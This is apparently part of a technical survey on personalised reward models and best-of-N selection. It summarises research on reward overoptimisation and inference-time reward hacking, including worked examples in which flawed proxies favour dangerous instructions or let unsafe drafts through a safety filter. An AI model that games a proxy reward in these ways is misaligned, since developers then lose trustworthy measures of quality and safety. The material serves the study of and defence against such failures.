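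This network's choices improved with more drafts on all nine datasets, which include news headlines and paper titles. A 30-million-parameter version captured between 12% and 66% of the available gain. General-purpose reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters captured at most 23%, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets, even though they had access to the same user history. Replacing squared error with a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of drafts changed the result by less than 0.005, so training on ROUGE scores had no clear advantage over training on comparisons made from them.

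To test how personal the selection was, Ma and colleagues also gave each user another user's fitted parameters or history on three datasets of product and business recommendations. ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008, both for their own network and for personal reward models such as LoRe, PReF and VPL. The generator had already read the user's profile, so all the drafts were personalised before selection. The same swap would be a useful check on Zhang and He's per-user models, which may have mostly learned to recognise a good headline.

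### How far to trust the forecast

Calling the formula a "forecast" overstates what it does. Zhang and He fit the product of c and σ to the perfect chooser's results on each task and measure the correlations using the drafts' true ROUGE scores. Anyone with those scores can compute the best-of-N result directly. The agreement does show that the average correlation explains most of the difference between the three reward models, since the fitted constant is the same for all of them.

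Errors on some tasks were larger than the small averages suggest. The pooled model's error was 8.8% on headlines and 7.4% on titles, and the ordinary per-user model's was 6.9% on product reviews. Measuring error as a percentage of the whole score can also make it look less important than it is. On abstracts written from a style description, perfect choice among 30 drafts beat random choice by only 12%, so the per-user model's 1.6% error on abstracts would be about a seventh of the most that selection could add.

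ROUGE lies between 0 and 1, so its tails are light enough for the upper bound to hold, but the gain can still grow at a different rate from the bound. On headlines, the perfect chooser's gain rose 94%, from 0.052 with 5 drafts to 0.101 with 30. Over the same range, the formula for the bound increases by 45%, and the gain would increase by 76% if rewards were exactly normal.

Linearity matters more, because best-of-N depends on the drafts with the highest scores. With 30 drafts, the chosen one is in the top 2.3% of the reward model's score distribution half the time. Zhang and He checked whether the average true reward on headlines rises in a straight line with the score, and found departures mainly at the rare extremes, where best-of-N makes its choice. They acknowledge that the correlation is usually weaker among high-scoring drafts. Their results show a mild effect of this kind, with the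 variance model capturing 56% of the available gain on headlines with 5 drafts and about 49% with 30.

The same overall correlation can therefore lead to different results. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that best-of-N keeps improving when errors are normally distributed and constant in size, but that heavy-tailed errors eventually cancel the gain, so the true reward falls as N grows. In their tests on real drafts, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) makes the related point that, on problems with right and wrong answers, a wrong answer can win if the scores of wrong answers vary widely enough, even though those scores are lower on average.

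### ROUGE as the truth

As in Pref-LaMP, ROUGE measures how closely a draft resembles one text the user wrote. Neither Zhang and He nor Ma and colleagues asked users which drafts they preferred. Ma and colleagues also found that ROUGE-L and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, gave the same draft the highest score in only 12% to 37% of cases. Their network still beat the general-purpose reward models on BLEU, which it had not been trained on.

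Zhang and He ran a similar check on headlines, measuring similarity in meaning. Random choice scored 0.372, the pooled model 0.348, the ordinary per-user model 0.362 and the variance model 0.392. The variance model's improvement is therefore not limited to exact word matches, although this measure also compares each draft with a single headline.

They also asked a GPT-class language model to rate the headlines after reading the user's history. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with ROUGE, and they conclude that general-purpose models cannot recognise a user's style. But the model ranked the user's own headline among the top 5 of 30 in 34.7% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance, so its ratings evidently contain some information that the correlation with ROUGE doesn't capture.

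ROUGE is not an especially good test of style. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how often several measures could match a sample of an author's writing to the right one of two other texts. ROUGE-1 chose the text by the same author 70% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4.1 as a judge. When the choice was between a model's imitation of the author and its unpersonalised writing, ROUGE-1 was right 61% of the time and GPT-4.1 68%. The task is easier for ROUGE in the headline experiment because the texts being compared are about the same article.

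*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026), a newer study, reports more favorable results for simple measures. It compared 32 measures with human ratings in ten languages. Language-model judges correlated better with the human ratings, but some measures based on word overlap or text embeddings predicted style ratings at least as well after calibration to the human scale. No single measure did well on every language and quality.

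### Users with short histories

All the users in these experiments with per-user models had unusually long histories, and Zhang and He leave new users to other methods. Each reward model could learn from up to 3,000 scored examples on the short tasks and 5,000 on the long ones. Zhang and He also retrained the variance model for headlines on part of each user's data. When choosing among 30 drafts, the model scored 0.130 with a tenth of the data, 0.141 with half and 0.179 with all of it, compared with about 0.128 for random choice. Half the data therefore gave only about a quarter of the full gain over random choice.

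## How hard an imperfect reward model can be optimised

If the true reward rises linearly with a reward model's score, every extra draft helps, at a rate that depends on the correlation between the score and the true reward. Under strong optimisation, however, the true reward often rises at first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and later work has tried to explain when the fall begins and how to avoid it.

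### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring the curve with human labels would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as an oracle instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the oracle.

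For best-of-N, the oracle's score followed the formula

gain in true reward = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b are constants for each proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the steered model and the base model. This divergence is the average, over the steered model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the steering has made them. The usual formula for best-of-N is

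KL divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive the formula above, let u be the share of the base model's possible answers that score lower than a given draft. For a single random draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of N drafts multiplies the likelihood of a draft at position u by N × u^(N−1), and the formula is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen drafts. The derivation assumes that no two drafts tie. A base model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of 0 at any N, so *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats the formula as an upper bound.

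With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| N | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, or about 147 drafts. Sixteen drafts already bring 90% of the possible gain, and a thousand bring 95%, so missing the peak by a wide margin loses little of the gain. If the proxy were worse, with b at 0.5, the peak would come at about six drafts and the largest gain would be half as big.

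Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Few products would sample that many drafts, but block-by-block steering can reach the same divergence with much less computation. Each choice among four candidate blocks adds up to 0.64 to the divergence, so ten choices can produce about as much divergence as best-of-1,600.

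Divergence alone doesn't determine when the true reward falls, though. Choosing among 30 candidate sentences at five successive points allows a divergence of about 12, yet the image-description method MRGD still produced fewer hallucinations with 30 candidates per sentence than with ten. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for another.

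Gui and colleagues prove that normally distributed noise of constant size cannot cause the fall, so the errors must get worse among the highest-scoring answers.

The true reward was higher with larger proxies and more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, though that threshold may be lower for today's backbones. Four passes over the same data didn't raise the true reward, whereas four times as much data raised it substantially. The size of the base model made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse a small reward model with a larger base model.

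*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates the useful amount of optimisation to the number of comparisons. With a 70-billion-parameter oracle and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the gain grew roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Once the number of comparisons is the limit, further divergence adds no gain, and going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about 15%.

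The rise and fall also occurs with recent models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict to train a creative-writing model of the same size, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the oracle. The writing model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. A writing model trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542 at that step, so optimising for too long had removed the benefit of training the judge.

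A proxy reward that rises while the true reward falls is a clear sign of overoptimisation, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that not every case of reward hacking shows this pattern. A flaw can be present from the start, or it can raise the proxy without changing quality. The gap between the two scores is also a poor measure of reward hacking, because it changes with the proxy's units.

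### The turning point

A developer would like to know whether a fall, once it starts, continues. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem for steering methods with a single strength setting. They describe each draft by its position u in the proxy's ranking and assume that the true reward is bounded. The method has to meet two conditions:

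1. When one compares a stronger setting with a weaker one, the ratio of a draft's two probabilities must rise with u.
2. When the setting increases slightly, the proportional change in a draft's probability must vary continuously with u and be greater for higher u.

By the theorem, the average true reward then changes direction at most once as the setting increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

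Best-of-N meets both conditions, and so does best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples one more draft than that number, and keeps the draft with the highest score. Unlike N, μ can take any positive value. If the proxy scores are evenly distributed, best-of-Poisson also closely approximates the exponential formula for the aligned distribution, with a divergence at most 0.007 higher at the same average proxy reward.

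These conditions are not quite sufficient. Suppose the true reward is 1 for drafts between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-N, the average true reward rises to 0.63 at N = 3, falls to 0.27 at N = 26, rises to 0.70 at about N = 255, and then falls permanently. The proof mistakenly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the setting. The conclusion holds if the true reward has only one peak or one trough along the proxy's ranking. Without that assumption, the true reward can fall at moderate N and still recover later.

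A single-peaked example shows how few errors can make the true reward fall as optimisation increases. Suppose a draft's true reward is u − u^100, where u is its rank under the proxy, scaled from 0 to 1. The true reward is almost exactly u for the lowest-ranked 95% of drafts, but it drops to 0.62 at the 99th percentile and to 0 at the very top. The correlation between the proxy's ranking and the true reward is 0.97, but the average true reward under best-of-N peaks at 0.82 with ten drafts and falls to 0.49 with 100, the same as for a single random draft.

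To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues look for the N at which the average of

true reward × (1/N + ln u)

over the selected drafts is zero. The term in brackets is the rate at which drafts at position u become more common as N grows. At N = 10, it is positive for drafts above the 90th percentile and negative for the rest. The average is therefore the change in true reward from a small increase in N, and at the peak that change is zero. The calculation, called HedgeTune, needs only a sample of drafts with both proxy and true scores.

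Khalaf and colleagues also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which draws one of the N drafts at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the scores. In one test, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong about those with the highest scores. When it was wrong about the top 5%, the tuned version averaged about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

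A more realistic test used 44-million-parameter proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning stopped the optimisation near the peak of the true reward when that reward rose and then fell. If a proxy disagreed with the oracle throughout, the best setting was to leave the base model unchanged. Proxies this small are more likely to make bad errors than a typical reward model. Using a single N for all prompts is also a compromise, because the proxy may be wrong about its top-ranked answers on one prompt but not on another.

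### Coverage and pessimism

Extra drafts help most when good answers are rare. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) weighs this benefit against the harm from reward errors. It uses two quantities to compare best-of-N with some better way of answering the same prompt.

The reward error, ε, is the square root of the average squared difference between proxy and true reward on the base model's answers. The coverage coefficient, C, describes how rare the better method's answers are under the base model, so a high C means poor coverage. Each answer has a ratio, its probability under the better method divided by its probability under the base model, and C is the average of this ratio over the better method's answers. If the base model writes a good answer 5% of the time and the better method is the base model restricted to good answers, C is 20.

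For rewards between 0 and R, and N at least a constant times C × ln(R/ε), Huang and colleagues prove that

shortfall of best-of-N ≤ constant × [R × C × ln(R/ε)/N + ε × √N].

As N increases, the first term, which reflects the risk that none of the drafts is good, shrinks, while the second, which reflects the reward model's mistakes, grows. For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the proxy scores every answer correctly except for one kind of worthless answer, which it scores 1. If the base model writes such an answer 1% of the time, ε is only 0.1, but best-of-16 returns one about 15% of the time and best-of-100 about 63% of the time.

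With the best choice of N, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to (R × C × ε² × ln(R/ε))^(1/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4, however much computation it uses. Best-of-N can't always reach this limit. Reducing the reward error to an eighth would also reduce the limit to an eighth, but would reduce best-of-N's guaranteed shortfall only to about a quarter.

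Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential formula with

new probability = base probability × max(0, (proxy reward − λ)/beta).

It works in three steps:

1. The base model writes N drafts, and the proxy scores them.
2. The program finds the λ at which the multipliers of these drafts average 1.
3. The base model writes new drafts. The program accepts each one with a probability proportional to its multiplier and returns the first that it accepts.

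Suppose the base model can write only four answers, each equally often, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and beta is 0.25. Then λ is 0.33, and the multipliers are 0, 0.27, 1.07 and 2.67. Applying these multipliers would return the top answer 67% of the time, whereas best-of-N with a large N would return it almost always.

No multiplier can exceed 1 + R/beta, which is 5 in this example. The program would therefore return the worthless answer at most about 5% of the time, however many drafts the base model wrote. But the same limit applies to an excellent answer that the base model writes 1% of the time. The program can't tell the two apart, so it gives up most of the benefit of rare good answers to avoid rare bad ones.

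The guarantee for this method is

shortfall ≤ constant × [ε√C + beta × C + ε²/beta],

provided that N is large enough for the chosen beta. It doesn't get worse as N grows. If beta is about ε/√C, the whole expression is proportional to ε√C, which matches the limit for any method apart from the constant. A developer doesn't know ε or C, so beta still needs tuning, but afterwards extra drafts can't push the result below the guaranteed level.

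On the GSM8K maths problems, increasing N first raised and then lowered the accuracy of best-of-N with several base models, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not drop in this way. However, best-of-N comes close to the pessimistic method's guarantee if none of the answers in the comparison is much rarer under the base model than the others, as in the example with a C of 20. In that case the main difficulty is choosing N.

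### Correct rankings and large errors

Both guarantees from Huang and colleagues depend on how far the proxy's scores are from the true rewards, which accuracy on comparisons doesn't measure. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between an answer's proxy reward and its true reward the preference residual. Under the exponential formula, the residual distorts an answer's weight by a factor of exp(residual/beta), so halving beta squares that factor.

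A reward model can have a perfect training loss and arbitrarily large residuals. For example, suppose annotators compare direct answers only with other direct answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding the same number, however large, to the scores of all direct answers then changes none of the score differences that the training loss uses.

With numbers, suppose the prompt is a dangerous request and the base model finds four answers equally likely:

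| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful refusal | 3 | 1 |
| Curt refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Vague instructions | 1 | 3 |
| Precise instructions | 0 | 2 |

The proxy correctly ranks both pairs that annotators would label and matches the true reward gap in each. Without steering, the average true reward is 1.5. Steering by the true reward at beta 1 would raise it to 2.49, but steering by the proxy lowers it to 0.97.

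Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the loss from using a proxy is at most

constant × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root mean square residual).

Small residuals therefore guarantee a small loss, but the constant grows very fast as beta falls. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant in the proof is 7.4 at beta 1 and 109 at beta 0.5. As steering gets stronger, the bound soon exceeds the largest possible loss. The bound can also be too pessimistic because adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt can increase the residuals without changing the steered text.

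As a remedy, the paper proposes training on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of judges who prefer an answer determines the reward gap if enough of them compare the same or linked pairs, so the paper's claim that the model captures only which answer is better is too sweeping. But those shares are hard to estimate from a few thousand pairs with one label each, and a strength rating directly supplies some of the missing information.

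Strength ratings wouldn't fix the example above if annotators still compared only answers of the same kind, since the proxy already gets those gaps right. They would have to compare a refusal with a direct answer, or rate each answer on a fixed scale. A developer who collects a few thousand comparisons should therefore include pairs whose two answers come from different sources, such as a cautious prompt and an ordinary one. Strength ratings would then help show how far apart the two groups are, although reward models have so far predicted such ratings poorly on new examples.

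### A safety filter combined with a quality reward

A developer can use a harmlessness reward as a filter instead of adding it to a quality reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a program that samples N drafts, discards those with a safety score below a threshold, and returns the remaining draft with the highest quality score. Errors in the two reward models can combine when they are used this way.

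The filter lets some unsafe drafts through, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. The quality reward may then favour those drafts over the safe ones, which they call amplification. How much amplification occurs depends on which group has more drafts with extremely high scores. For any score t, let A be the chance that a single draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B be the same chance for an unsafe draft. The probability of returning an unsafe draft is at least

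(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N

and at most

1 − (1 − B)^N + (1 − A − B)^N.

The lower bound is the chance that at least one unsafe draft scores above t and no safe draft does. If 1% of all drafts are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe draft, the program returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. If instead 1% of drafts are safe and outscore every unsafe draft that passes, the upper bound falls from 37% at N = 100 to 0.7% at N = 500. More drafts can therefore make the same filter safer or less safe, depending on the quality reward.

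Average error is a poor predictor of whether the program will return an unsafe answer. Wachi and colleagues prove that even when unsafe drafts are arbitrarily rare and both models have arbitrarily small average errors, the program can be almost certain to return an unsafe answer once N is large enough. If one draft in a thousand is unsafe, 3,000 drafts can be enough for a 95% chance of this. The quality reward only has to overrate the few drafts that the filter has misjudged.

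Wachi and colleagues extend the idea of coverage to limit amplification. Let κ be the unsafe share of the drafts that pass the filter, and let C measure how far the final choice departs from picking one of those drafts at random, with C = 1 for a random pick. Then

probability of an unsafe answer ≤ κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

They apply the pessimistic formula to the drafts that pass the filter, which keeps C at or below 1 + R/beta, where R is now the range of the quality scores. With κ at 1%, R at 1 and beta at 0.25, the bound on the unsafe share is 21% for any N. A simpler argument shows that the unsafe share can't exceed 5% for this method, because no draft becomes more than five times as likely as before. Removing the original 1% would take a better filter.

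In experiments with language models, the researchers separated two causes of unsafe answers. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one unsafe draft passes the filter, and such a draft may then outrank every safe one. The second cause became more likely as N grew and drove the increase in unsafe answers. Replacing the quality reward changed the amount of amplification, and a different safety filter produced the same pattern. The pessimistic method was not safer than best-of-N with every quality reward.

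The same risk applies to any minimum score, including a rule that discards drafts with low predicted correctness before ranking the rest. The theorems assume that the drafts are complete and independent, so they don't cover steering by token or block, where a filter would also have to score unfinished text.

### Ensembles, restraint and trusted labels

One remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of the five models five times on the same preference data. The 25 resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when choosing the best of 16 drafts, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different drafts more than half the time.

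Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single models, whether the program used the mean score, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Ensembles worked better when their models came from different pretraining runs, because models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same drafts. Fine-tuning one backbone five times with LoRA therefore gives less protection, although it takes little compute. Backbones from different developers might be a practical substitute for separate pretraining runs, but the experiment did not include them.

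Ensembles didn't prevent hacking when all the models shared a mistake. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became too short, and those optimised for quality became too wordy. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models reduces the loss in proportion to 1/√n, but only if the models' errors average out to zero. Suppose each model has a typical error of 1 of its own and a typical error of 0.5 shared with the others. One model's total error is then 1.12, and the average of five has an error of 0.67, but adding more models can't bring it below 0.5.

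Taking the median or minimum of several scores also requires a shared zero point, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Optimising less, with a smaller N or a larger beta, also helps against shared errors and takes no extra work to implement, but it gives up some of the gain. On the invented curve at the start of this section, stopping at 16 drafts instead of 147 loses a tenth of the achievable improvement and saves nearly nine tenths of the work. The loss is larger when good answers are rare. If only 1% of the base model's drafts are good, a set of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one.

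Choosing N or beta well requires some labels that can stand in for the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula for predicting the gain in true reward at any beta. It uses only unsteered drafts, each with a proxy score and a true score. They needed about a thousand drafts per prompt for their estimates, which is feasible when another reward model supplies the true scores but not when people do.

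Comparing a few settings directly takes less work. A developer can generate best-of-4 and best-of-16 answers to 200 prompts and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer. The standard error of the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline but not to locate the peak exactly. That may be precise enough to choose a setting, since the curve is usually flat near its peak.

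The labels also have to be independent of the reward model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues' larger evaluation model was trained on the same preference data as their small reward models, so they added a second judge that was not. For a personal reward model, the natural judge is the user. Someone who has supplied only ten comparisons can't provide 200 more for tuning, so the developer would have to set N or beta from other users' results, even though the reward model may be less accurate for this user than for the others.
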